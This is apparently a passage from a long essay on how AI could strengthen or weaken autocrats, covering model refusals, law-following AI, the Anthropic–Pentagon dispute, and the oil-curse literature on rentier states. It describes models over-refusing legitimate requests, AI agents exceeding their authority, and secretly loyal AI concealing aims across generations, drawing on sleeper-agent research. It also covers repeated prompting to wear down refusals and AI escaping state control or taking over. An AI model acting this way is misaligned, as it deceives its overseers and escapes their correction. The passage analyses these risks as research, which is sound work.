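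Models may also defer to rank. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI agent made unsafe requests to another. Agents in the lower-status role complied more often. The unsafe requests included asking for a dirty joke, so this is weak evidence about how models would behave in a military chain of command.

A more relevant test used requests to break the laws of war. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 such requests, including some for advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of them, and the best refused more than 98%. The paper calls these refusals encouraging but fragile.

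A ruler can also repeat an order that a model has refused. Suppose the model refuses 98% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that it complies at least once is then about 64% over 50 attempts and about 98% over 200. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses once will often refuse the same wording again. But a model that starts afresh each time has no record of the earlier attempts, whereas an official asked 50 times could have warned a judge or a journalist.

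Reliable refusal by machines could still limit a ruler more than refusal by people. An officer who considers disobeying has to guess what his colleagues will do, but if one copy of a model refuses an order, the other copies will probably refuse it too. A ruler whose whole army ran on such a model could lose control of all of it at once, though he could also regain control of all of it at once by changing the model.

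### Legitimacy or law

Developers have two broad ways to build refusal into a model. They can ask it to judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, or they can tell it to follow the law.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes the first approach by asking Claude to be one of the "many hands" that refuse to help with an illegitimate power grab. OpenAI also says its models should not erode civic participation, as Martorell and colleagues note.

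Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed the second approach, which they call law-following AI. Such an agent would refuse to break the law even if its owner told it to. The advantage is that legislatures and courts set the standard, not a private company.

But someone still has to turn the law into instructions or training for a machine. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that properly working machines are "embodiments of law". A law-following machine would embody the law as its developers understood it, including their mistakes.

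In easy cases, a model should act the same way whether it judges legitimacy or follows the law of almost any open society. For example, it should refuse to fire on a peaceful march or to invent evidence against an opposition senator.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes rules to make autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. Judges or a legal review panel could have an off switch, or developers could train the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight, or both. An off switch would also work on a drone that doesn't understand its orders, but only if judges were willing to use it and engineers had not disconnected it.

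### When the ruler controls the courts

Events in Pakistan in November 2007 show how law-following AI could go wrong. On the day Pervez Musharraf suspended the constitution and began replacing judges, seven members of the supreme court ordered officials and army officers not to carry out his decree.

A law-following AI in the interior ministry would have had to decide which judges had legal authority. It would have served Musharraf if it had accepted the new court, while obeying the judges he removed would have meant taking a side in a political struggle, though arguably the right side.

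Developers could prepare for this case by telling the AI to ignore judges appointed during an emergency. A more patient ruler would be harder to guard against. Suppose he wins an election, waits for judges to retire and replaces them with friends by the correct procedure. Parliament then bans associations that receive foreign money, and the court upholds the ban. The ruler orders the ministry's AI to list the members of every banned association and freeze their accounts. Because the order is formally legal, an AI that follows the law complies.

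An AI that judges legitimacy might refuse, but it would have to conclude that the country's highest court is no longer a real court. The ruler's lawyers could give it a hundred pages arguing that the court is real, and he could control much of the news it reads. The law itself does not solve this problem. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1944 warning that the law can make arbitrary action legal.

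Models may already favour whoever has the rules on their side. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes how they refuse to help people get round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. In one example, a volunteer wanted to leave water in a desert for refugees after a new law made this a crime. He asked how to disable the tracker on his truck, and GPT-5.4 Mini refused. A model might have other reasons to refuse to help someone tamper with a tracker. But if models behaved the same way under a captured court, they could help the official with his list of members and refuse to help the members avoid him.

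A model's refusals can also protect the ruler directly. A developer under an autocrat's control could train a model to refuse to help people organise a strike. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity to examine whether models' refusals follow the patterns of authoritarian censorship.

### Machines that judge their rulers

A machine that decides which orders are legitimate has power of its own. A colonel who refuses an order may have to explain himself to a court martial, but no court can punish a model, and its developer may be unable to say exactly why it refused. If half of a government's offices used the same model, its standard of legitimacy would in effect become national policy without a vote in parliament.

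In Hall's example, an official who wants to "streamline content moderation workflows" may be doing ordinary administration or building a censorship system, and the model often has too little context to distinguish the two. If it refused everything that someone could misuse, it would be useless for most public work. Hall thinks developers should make models better at recognising what they are helping to build, while democratic institutions, regulation and contracts determine how the models should respond. This is sensible for an open society, but it doesn't help once a ruler has captured those institutions.

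The models' judgements can also contain biases that nobody voted for. When Martorell and colleagues swapped the nationalities in otherwise identical requests, models refused to help weaken someone on the Chinese side more often than someone on the American side. American and Chinese models showed the same bias. The gap in refusal rates was small, at most 1.7 percentage points, but a government could reasonably object to any gap.

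A more basic problem is that the owner can change the model. Under its constitution, Claude should refuse to help with a power grab, even by Anthropic, but Anthropic could train a version without that instruction. A government that seized the model could try to do the same. Retraining may sometimes be unnecessary. *AuAu* (2026) found that a simple authoritarian instruction from the operator greatly increased models' authoritarian tendencies, and that only two of the 17 models tested were robust.

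Better training can still make misuse harder. According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic now uses his scenarios to train and evaluate Claude, and Claude Opus 4.8 performed better on them. Hall wants to keep some future scenarios secret, because training on a test can raise a model's score without making it much better at recognising new cases. He also thinks the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's safeguards.

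If a model were built to refuse some of a ruler's orders, he would for now need skilled engineers to retrain it. They would know what they were changing, and could refuse or tell a journalist. But far fewer people would have this chance to refuse than in an army or a civil service, and even they would lose it if AI could do the retraining.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense raised the question of whether a model's maker may refuse a government. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI for national security. Partners such as the software company Palantir had also deployed Claude in classified networks.

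Early in the year, Amodei set red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by Hall, called this an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would go to jail rather than follow an unconstitutional order.

According to The Decoder, Amodei rejects AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda against a democracy's own population, but accepts the same tools against foreign autocracies. He also sees legitimate uses for autonomous weapons in defending democracies, though he worries that they would leave too few "fingers on the button".

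The government has a serious case for making these decisions itself. Americans elect the president and Congress, and courts can stop unlawful orders, but nobody elected Anthropic. A company with a veto could use it in the middle of a war, or for reasons that most citizens reject. Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do.

On the other side, a company that refuses to supply a tool isn't governing the country, since officials can buy from someone else. Existing law may also permit too much. In his policy essay, Amodei points out that the US government can buy data Americans shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. AI makes this far more revealing than it was when legislators wrote the rules. Amodei wants Congress to close this loophole. Until it does, a promise to use AI only lawfully would still allow a great deal of domestic surveillance.

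Amodei also wants Congress to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. That would turn one of his company's conditions into a law passed by elected legislators, which would answer much of Hegseth's objection. Amodei doesn't want companies to have the final say, and argues that companies and governments both need checks on their power. As head of Anthropic, he has an obvious interest in how others draw those limits.

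A company's refusal only weakly limits a ruler who has other suppliers, such as the makers of the more compliant models in Hall's tests. A company can also cut off a customer who uses a model on the company's computers, but a state with its own copy can keep using it. Working through partners also makes it harder for a company to control how its model is used. The Decoder notes that US immigration authorities use Palantir to track down migrants, and argues that Anthropic's products could help strengthen autocracy at home even if this doesn't fundamentally contradict Amodei's red lines.

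An autocrat has even less reason to worry about a domestic supplier, because he can replace its managers or take over the company. A supplier's refusal is most useful where courts protect companies from the government, and rulers in those places already face other limits.

### Singular and secret loyalty

If no operator, model or maker refuses, the ruler may get AI with singular loyalty, meaning that it puts his orders above the law. Forethought describes how this could happen even if nobody is planning a coup.

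In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival state. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders. In another, a popular president demands that AI systems across the government put his directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Some officials resign and the media protest, but judges under pressure let the plan go ahead.

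These systems would be openly loyal to the ruler, so opponents could at least object before he used them. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the law and the public but works for someone else. Forethought compares it to a human spy.

Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk here. A chief executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass that loyalty to the next until systems loyal to him controlled weapons, and no human employee would have to know. Forethought also points to experiments with "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. These experiments show that a model can conceal an aim, but not that a secret loyalty could last through several generations and go undetected in a military's own tests.

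Secret loyalty could threaten rulers as well as the public. A president who buys an automated army has to trust that it won't obey the founder of the company that built it. To check, he needs specialists who understand the systems well and don't work for the founder, so he may come to depend on auditors instead of generals.

### Machines that obey nobody

Veitch, a law professor in Hong Kong, doubts that any state can control advanced AI. He uses the term "a-legality" for conduct that the law cannot classify as legal or illegal. When a company copies songs to train a model, a court can decide whether the company broke the law. But Veitch argues that when the model makes decisions that nobody programmed, no legal person has made them, and the threat of punishment has no effect on the model.

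He expects governments to build such systems into their basic work and then lose control of them. He thinks autocracies are just as vulnerable as democracies, and compares them to a government that can't stop the wind from blowing pollution across its borders. He also describes AI agents that run on blockchains (shared records that no single party controls) and could manage their own money and computing resources beyond the reach of any state.

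If Veitch is right, AI could make autocrats less secure. But his legal argument is more relevant to courts than to dictators. A dictator can cut the power to a model's data centre without first establishing that the model is legally responsible. The comparison with pollution also fits agents running outside his territory better than it fits a system in his own interior ministry.

Veitch argues more convincingly that AI becomes harder to withdraw as governments rely on it more. A ruler whose police, tax offices and army all run on AI might be unable to switch it off without losing control of the country. Veitch gives no example of a government in this position. The Hugging Face incident that Dean Ball described is more concrete evidence that AI agents can exceed their authority, though those agents were not running a state.

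Unreliable machines could protect the public by making rulers cautious. A ruler who thought his robot guards might turn on him would have a reason to keep human guards, and would still have to worry about whether they would obey. Forethought similarly thinks people are less likely to attempt a coup with obviously misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

But if the AI hid those aims, the ruler would have no such warning. Someone planning a coup would find it hard to check the AI for hidden aims, because he couldn't bring in many experts without revealing a plan that most people would oppose. A ruler who trusted the machines might dismiss his soldiers, and learn that the machines wouldn't obey him only when he had nobody left to send against them.

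If an AI system abandoned a dictator, his subjects would not necessarily be freer. Soldiers who abandon a dictator usually have families in the country and must go on living among its people. The AI would have no such ties, and might need the population's work as little as he did. Veitch expects large and irreversible harm if states lose control of AI. After an AI takeover, the public might have even less influence over the machines than it had over the dictator.

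## Rulers who live on oil and other natural resources

A ruler whose machines obey him still has to pay for them. Most rulers tax what their subjects earn, but some live mainly on rent. Rent is income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, and earning it takes little labour from the population. Kuwait's wells would produce just as much oil if Kuwaitis were uneducated or miserable. States that live on rent are therefore the closest thing in history to a test of how rulers treat people whose work they don't need.

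### The rentier state

The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, in a study of Iran. He meant a state that receives large rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, points out that these rents don't come only from oil. Egypt, for example, earns rents from ships that use the Suez Canal, and foreign aid can count as a rent.

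In 1987 Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition of a rentier state. The government must receive the rents directly, and only a few people may help produce them, while everyone else distributes or spends the money. A country that exports coffee does not qualify, because growing coffee takes many workers and the buyers pay the growers before the government gets anything.

Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on the subject with Beblawi, contrasted states that hand out income from abroad with states that live by taxing production at home. A government that lives on taxes has to care whether its economy grows. A government that hands out oil money can survive a stagnant economy, and its subjects may find it hard to demand a say over money that never belonged to them.

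Terry Lynn Karl put more emphasis on the weakness of these states. In *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), she compared Venezuela with other oil exporters and with sixteenth-century Spain, which relied on silver from its American colonies. A government with plenty of oil money has little reason to build a competent tax office, and the officials and businesses that live on its spending resist any cuts. When the oil price falls, the government can neither raise taxes nor spend less. Rulers who rely on oil instead of taxpayers therefore depend heavily on a price they don't control.

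### How oil money could protect a ruler

The best-known explanation is that people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government. Historians have traced the growth of representative government in England and France partly to kings' need to raise taxes. Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family depended on money from merchants, who expected the rulers to consult them. In a history of Kuwait and Qatar that Ross cites, Jill Crystal found that oil made both governments less accountable to the merchants.

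John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, doubted that taxes had ever had this effect in the region. Heavy taxes there had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but he saw little evidence that taxpayers went on to demand democracy. If he is right, low taxes protect a ruler more from revolts than from demands for democracy.

Oil money can also buy support. Studies of Mexico suggest its oil boom in the 1970s helped sustain one-party rule. A government with enough money can hire the people who might otherwise lead independent unions or business associations, or set up official versions of those groups.

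The ruler can also spend the money on soldiers and police. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. Generous spending on the public may reduce people's desire to rebel, whereas a larger police force only makes them more afraid to.

The remaining explanation is that oil can raise incomes without moving people into skilled jobs. When a country grows rich by manufacturing, people move into these jobs, where they can organise and employers find them hard to replace. A country that grows rich from oil may never develop the organised workers who pushed for democracy elsewhere, even if its ruler neither plans this nor notices it.

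### What repression costs a ruler

Rents might make a ruler harsher because they reduce the share of revenue he loses in a crackdown. Suppose rents supply a share s of his revenue, and taxes on the rest of the economy supply the other 1 − s. A crackdown drives engineers abroad and frightens investors, which cuts the rest of the economy, and the taxes on it, by a fraction d. The rents continue, so the ruler loses (1 − s)d of his revenue. If d is 20%, he loses 18% of his revenue when rents supply a tenth of it and 2% when they supply nine tenths.

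Whether he accepts that loss depends on what the crackdown gains him. Suppose he has a 10% chance of losing power and all his revenue this year, and a crackdown would halve that chance. Without a crackdown, he keeps 90% of his full revenue on average.

| Rents as a share of revenue | Revenue lost to the crackdown | Average revenue the ruler can expect if he cracks down |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 77.9% |
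| 50% | 10% | 85.5% |
| 75% | 5% | 90.3% |
| 90% | 2% | 93.1% |

In this example, a ruler who cares only about revenue cracks down once more than about 74% of it comes from rents. Below that level, repression costs him more than it saves. But few rulers care only about revenue. One who expects prison or death if he loses power will accept a much larger loss of revenue, so a ruler without oil may also crack down.

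Rents also leave the ruler vulnerable to a fall in prices. If the oil price halves, a government that gets 90% of its revenue from oil loses 45% of its revenue, compared with 5% for a government that gets 10% from oil. Algeria's government cut spending after the price collapsed in 1986. Riots broke out across the country in October 1988, and the government then legalised opposition parties. In January 1992, the army cancelled the country's first multiparty parliamentary election when an Islamist party was about to win.

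### Ross's test across 113 countries

Ross tested whether oil makes governments less democratic, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. He checked whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, helped predict its score five years later. He controlled for the country's earlier score, its average income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to a group of rich, mostly Western states.

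Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A country as reliant on them as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would have a democracy score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. The same reliance on exports of other minerals would lower its score by 2.1 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state little rent.

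Ross also calculated how a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would affect a country of 20 million people. The country would lose 0.93 points if its average income was $800 a year and 0.16 points if it was $8,000. The field adds $500 per person, which is large compared with $800 but small compared with $8,000. Ross acknowledges that the difference in points comes from the way his equation measures income and oil, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that oil does more harm in poor countries.

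The results did not depend entirely on the Middle East. When Ross allowed for the Arabian Peninsula being different for reasons other than oil, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60% but remained statistically significant. However, a footnote reports that oil had no significant effect when he in effect compared each country only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as culture and colonial history. In that test, only income and the country's earlier score had significant effects.

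Ross then tried to explain the effect of oil by adding possible mechanisms to the equation. Adding taxes reduced the effect by 17%, whereas it should have disappeared if low taxes were the whole explanation. Adding government spending on goods, services and wages reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending reduced it by 6%. Most of the effect therefore remained unexplained, though Ross warns that his data on these mechanisms were incomplete.

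Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, but Ross found no significant evidence that a larger share of their workers served in them. They may have spent the money on better pay and weapons. Countries with more men and women in industrial jobs tended to become more democratic, but he found only weak evidence that oil keeps people out of such jobs. School enrolment made no clear difference, so his results don't support the popular idea that oil rulers stay in power by keeping people uneducated.

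### Two centuries of data

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this whole line of research in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that countries that depend on oil may have been autocratic for other reasons, and that comparing countries can't separate their effects from the effect of oil. For instance, a government too weak or corrupt to let other industries grow will end up both undemocratic and dependent on oil.

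Haber and Menaldo used data from 1800 to 2006 to check whether each of 53 countries that relied on natural resources became less democratic as its resource income grew. Eight did, 19 became more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical tests also showed no sign that resources made countries less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected to the comparison. Most oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil became much more democratic. The gains in oil states therefore don't necessarily mean that oil helped them. Researchers have to compare countries with and without oil to judge its effect.

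Andersen and Ross also objected that most of the years in the data provide little evidence about the effects of oil. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit, so rulers had less of it to live on. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. One study cited by Andersen and Ross estimates that these expropriations raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

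If this explanation is right, oil should have protected autocrats only after the nationalisations. The yearly chance that an autocracy became a democracy fits that prediction.

| Period | Oil worth over $100 per person | All other countries | Oil worth over $500 per person | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.74% | 1.67% | 1.90% | 1.66% |
| 1981–2002 | 1.56% | 3.70% | 0.74% | 3.51% |

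At the later annual rates, about 56% of autocracies below the $100 threshold would have become democratic between 1981 and 2002, compared with 29% of those above it and 15% of the major producers. The chance of becoming democratic barely changed between the two periods for oil producers in general, while it more than doubled for other autocracies. So oil mostly seems to have helped autocrats survive a period when many others fell.

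The link to nationalisation is less certain than the change. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove the link, and they did not test whether the effect appeared in each country after that country nationalised its oil. Such a test may be possible, since Mahdavi (2014) counted 45 oil nationalisations since the 1930s, some long before or after the 1970s.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) suggests that the oil curse began later, when the Cold War ended. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments had less reason to support friendly dictators and more freedom to demand elections in return for aid. Oil exporters could ignore such demands more easily than poor countries could. Andersen and Ross found the largest effect when they placed the change in the mid-1980s, which is too early for this explanation. But the two dates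 are too close together for the data to show which is right.

Oil is also not the main reason why some of these countries are more democratic than others. Andersen and Ross themselves estimate that it explains about 3% of the variation in oil producers' democracy scores after 1984. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several methods and measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect.

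### What later research adds

*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found that oil was associated with less democracy. The association was large enough to matter, but its size varied a lot between regions and between countries with different institutions. Ross (2015) reviewed the field and concluded that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

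Some newer studies address Haber and Menaldo's concern that countries with bad governments might rely more on oil. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* estimates the effect of oil production using differences in geology, which governments can't choose. It finds that oil makes countries richer but less democratic, and leaves their governments less able to collect taxes. Its results also suggest that well-governed countries are more likely to develop their oil, in which case simple comparisons between countries understate the harm. It finds no evidence that oil leads to more attempted coups or political purges.

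*Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates that countries' democracy scores were on average 8% lower than they would have been without their main oil discoveries. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. If oil protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* compares countries before and after their oil production peaked and concludes that the decline made their governments more democratic.

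The most recent evidence comes from Brazil, where the rules for sharing offshore oil royalties give some municipalities far more than others, almost at random. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) found in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* that the money helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak. The municipalities share national laws and history, so comparing them avoids many of the problems of comparing countries as different as Norway and Nigeria. But these mayors still face elections they can lose, so the study is better evidence that oil money helps incumbents win elections than that it protects autocracies.

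Oil may also protect whatever kind of government a country already has, a view that Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, attribute to several other researchers. That would help to explain Thad Dunning's finding, described in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, that Latin America's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours. However, Dunning also found that the region's dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that oil protects every government.

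Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still don't agree on whether oil harms democracy in general, but that there is substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule. The argument about AI needs only the second claim when it is applied to existing autocracies. It would also apply to democracies if living on rents were enough to turn an open society into an autocracy, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

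### Norway and Botswana

When drillers found the Ekofisk oil field in 1969, Norway had governed itself through parliament for decades and already had courts, unions, newspapers and an honest tax office. The government put most of the oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and by its own guideline it spends only about 3% of the fund's value a year. Norwegians still pay high taxes. Norway is not much of a rentier state, despite its oil, because its government chose to keep depending on taxpayers.

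Botswana is a harder case for the theory, because it was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966. Prospectors found large diamond deposits the next year. In Ross's data, Botswana relied more on non-fuel minerals than any other country, with mineral exports equal to 35% of its economy. Yet it held regular elections throughout and spent much of the diamond money on roads, schools and clinics.

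The same party won every election in Botswana for 58 years, so diamonds may have helped it stay in office. It lost in 2024, during a slump in the diamond market, and the president conceded and left office. Diamonds did not make Botswana an autocracy, and when the ruling party lost, it either could not overrule the voters or did not want to.

Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* likewise finds that oil has not fundamentally changed politics in Guyana, which began producing it in 2019. But Guyana has had the money for only a few years, and Norway and Botswana show that the political effects depend a lot on how a government uses such money.

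### Migrant workers in the Gulf

Being needed is not enough to give people leverage. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. They build towers, drive buses and staff hospitals, and the economy would stop within days if they all left, yet they have little power.

These migrant workers have almost no bargaining power. They can't vote, most can never become citizens, and their right to stay has usually depended on an employer. The authorities can deport people who organise a strike, and millions of others in South Asia and Africa would take their jobs. A ruler who needs workers but can replace any one of them can go on mistreating them as long as new ones keep arriving.

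Many citizens, by contrast, work in government jobs created mainly to employ them, and the state could do without much of this work. But citizens receive free health care and education, cheap electricity and often help with housing, because the ruling families want their loyalty and would find it much harder to deport them.

Citizens have lost a secure say in how the country is run. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, and its members have often criticized ministers in public. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He did not need parliament to approve taxes, because his government collects very little tax.

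### Equatorial Guinea before and after oil

In Equatorial Guinea, a small country in Central Africa, oil made a few people rich while most of the population stayed poor. Companies began producing large amounts of oil offshore in the 1990s, and for a time the country's average income was among the highest in Africa, but the government spent little on health or schools. In 2017 a French court convicted the president's son, who was also vice-president, of embezzling public money to pay for a life of luxury in Paris.

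Equatorial Guinea's dictatorship is older than its oil wealth, so the country is a less clear example of the rentier argument than it first appears. President Teodoro Obiang took power in 1979, long before the oil, by overthrowing his uncle Francisco Macías Nguema, who had been far more brutal. Macías ruled a poor country that lived on cocoa, so he needed workers. When the Nigerian labourers who picked the crop left in the mid-1970s, he forced citizens to work on the plantations. Perhaps a third of the population fled or died under his rule, and the cocoa trade collapsed.

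Under the model, Macías should have treated his people better than Obiang did, because he depended on their work for his revenue. Instead, he let the economy collapse. Eritrea's government has also ruled without oil. It has held no national election since independence in 1993, and it keeps many conscripts in national service for years, often as cheap labour on construction sites and farms. Hundreds of thousands of Eritreans have fled, which is one of the few ways they can withhold their work.

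A ruler who needs people's labour may therefore bargain with them or force them to work. Forced labour is most practical when guards can easily see whether someone is working, as on a plantation or building site. It is much less practical for engineers or doctors, who can do their jobs badly without anyone noticing, so a ruler who wants a modern economy has more reason to keep his subjects content. Skilled workers in countries that would otherwise depend on their skills probably have the most to lose from rents.

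### Paying people who could revolt

Oil rulers spend heavily on their people, which counts against the claim that they can ignore them. In early 2011, as protests brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, Saudi Arabia's king announced new spending of about $130 billion, or roughly $7,000 for each Saudi citizen. The plans included half a million homes, higher pay and unemployment benefits. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then worth about $3,600, and more than a year of free basic food, officially to celebrate national anniversaries.

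The Saudi government paid these citizens so much because it feared what they might do while neighbouring rulers were falling, not because it needed them to work harder. Payments made out of fear are less secure than wages, because a ruler can stop them once police or, as Xu argued, surveillance can remove the threat more cheaply.

Bahrain's king tried both money and force. He promised each family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, just before the protests planned for 14 February 2011. Huge crowds still protested, mostly members of the Shia majority, which had long complained of discrimination by the Sunni ruling family. A month later, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police entered the country, and Bahrain's own forces cleared the streets. Those forces included many Sunni recruits from countries such as Pakistan, Jordan and Yemen. Oil money, much of it from Bahrain's richer neighbours,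 paid for these foreign troops and recruits, who had few ties to the protesters.

### Guards, officials and oil workers

A ruler who lives on resource rents can do without taxpayers, but he still needs people to guard him and run his government. Saudi Arabia's 2011 spending plan created 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, which controls the police. Officials must also keep the lists of citizens who receive housing and benefits. Equatorial Guinea's president, Teodoro Obiang, protected himself for years with Moroccan guards, who had no relatives or political allies in the country, and gave important posts to members of his family.

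Producing oil also takes some workers, and they can have great leverage because there are so few of them. In the model, the rents continue during a crackdown. Suppose instead that oil workers strike in protest and cut the rents by half. A ruler who gets nine tenths of his revenue from oil then loses 45% of his revenue to the strike and another 2% to the damage to the rest of the economy. He can reduce this danger by leaving production to foreign staff on offshore platforms, as in Equatorial Guinea, but then he depends on the companies that employ them.

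In Iran, the country that inspired Mahdavy's theory, the Shah had spent much of the oil money on one of the largest armies in the region. In the autumn of 1978 the oil workers joined the protests against him, and their strikes cut production from about six million barrels a day to well under half that. The Shah left the country in January 1979. His army still had its weapons, but on 11 February its commanders declared it neutral, and his government fell the same day.

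## When AI and not labour produces the wealth

Oil lets a ruler live without taxing his people's work, but most countries have little of it. If AI and robots did most of the work people are now paid to do, any state with enough computing power might be able to do the same. In *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng feared that the ruling class in some countries would decide that most people didn't matter once production no longer depended on them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) developed this worry into a chain of steps.

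### From junior staff to the state budget

Drago and Laine begin by imagining a firm in 2030 that can use an AI system to do a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. At first the firm fires nobody and hires fewer graduates. Later systems can handle longer tasks, and a recession or a bad quarter gives the firm a reason to lay off its remaining juniors. It then lays off managers until only the top executives remain. Firms that hold back from replacing their workers lose business to their competitors.

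If AI rather than labour produced the wealth, money would buy more than it does today. An investor who wants a brilliant researcher now has to recognise one, outbid everyone else and hope she cares about the project, whereas anyone with enough chips could run copies of a brilliant AI researcher. Income would go to the owners of AI, chips, robots and power plants, and people who start with nothing would have few ways to rise.

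These are predictions, and Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the changes down. They expect robots to arrive later than AI that does office work, and they call the firm with no human employees their most speculative claim.

Drago and Laine infer the rest of the chain from incentives. A state that taxes wages gets some of its money back when it builds a school, because educated people earn more. If its revenue comes from AI companies instead, it gets no such return, so they expect it to spend less on schools and on anything else that makes people productive. They also expect firms to stop using pay to compete for staff. People whose work nobody needs lose their bargaining power, because threatening to stop work no longer has any effect.

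But governments may not act on this incentive, since they also build schools because voters want them. Drago and Laine accept that institutions change slowly, but argue that competition between states eventually forces them to change. They give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could carry bronze weapons. This elite dominated the battlefield until iron made it possible to arm much larger armies, and power spread again. By the same logic, states that spend their money on data centres might outcompete states that spend it on people. Competition forces change by defeating or weakening the states that don't adapt, so a rich democracy without dangerous neighbours could resist it for a long time. The oil evidence also supports Drago and Laine's argument less than they suggest, because it is much stronger for existing autocracies than for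 democracies.

### Comparative advantage

This path to control fails at an early step if people's work keeps its value. Many economists expect it to, because of comparative advantage. By this principle, two producers can both gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up the least other output, even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an hour of computing time can produce 100 reports or 20 lessons, and a person can produce one report or one lesson in an hour. Using the machine for a lesson means giving up five reports, while using the person means giving up only one, so the machine should write and the person should teach. If a report sells for $10, each lesson from the machine means losing $50 worth of reports. The teacher can therefore charge up to $50 a lesson, even though the machine teaches 20 times as fast.

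Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies this to radiologists. The computing time an AI would spend on one patient's case could instead go to reading thousands of other scans, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human. Noah Smith popularized the argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called such jobs possible, not certain.

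Suppose computing becomes abundant, with so many new chips in use that the price of a report falls to 50 cents. A machine lesson now costs $2.50, and the teacher can't charge more than that, so eight lessons a day bring her at most $20. Her comparative advantage in teaching hasn't changed, but she can't live on $20 a day if food and rent cost $40.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which we still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

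Twenty dollars a day might buy a good life if machines also made food and housing cheap. So the outcome depends heavily on things that both people and machines need, such as land and energy. Smith allows for this too, and his optimism doesn't extend to a world where farmers have to bid against data centres for electricity.

### What happens to wages in growth models

Economists usually study this question by assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the work people do. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Anton Korinek adds the number of machines to the number of workers in the formula for output, so a million new machines have the same effect on wages as a million new workers.

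Barnett's version shows how large that effect could be. In a standard formula, the wage is proportional to A × (K/L)^0.4, where A is the level of technology, K is capital such as factories and roads, L is the number of workers, human or artificial, and the exponent is illustrative. If AI multiplies L by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages stay the same.

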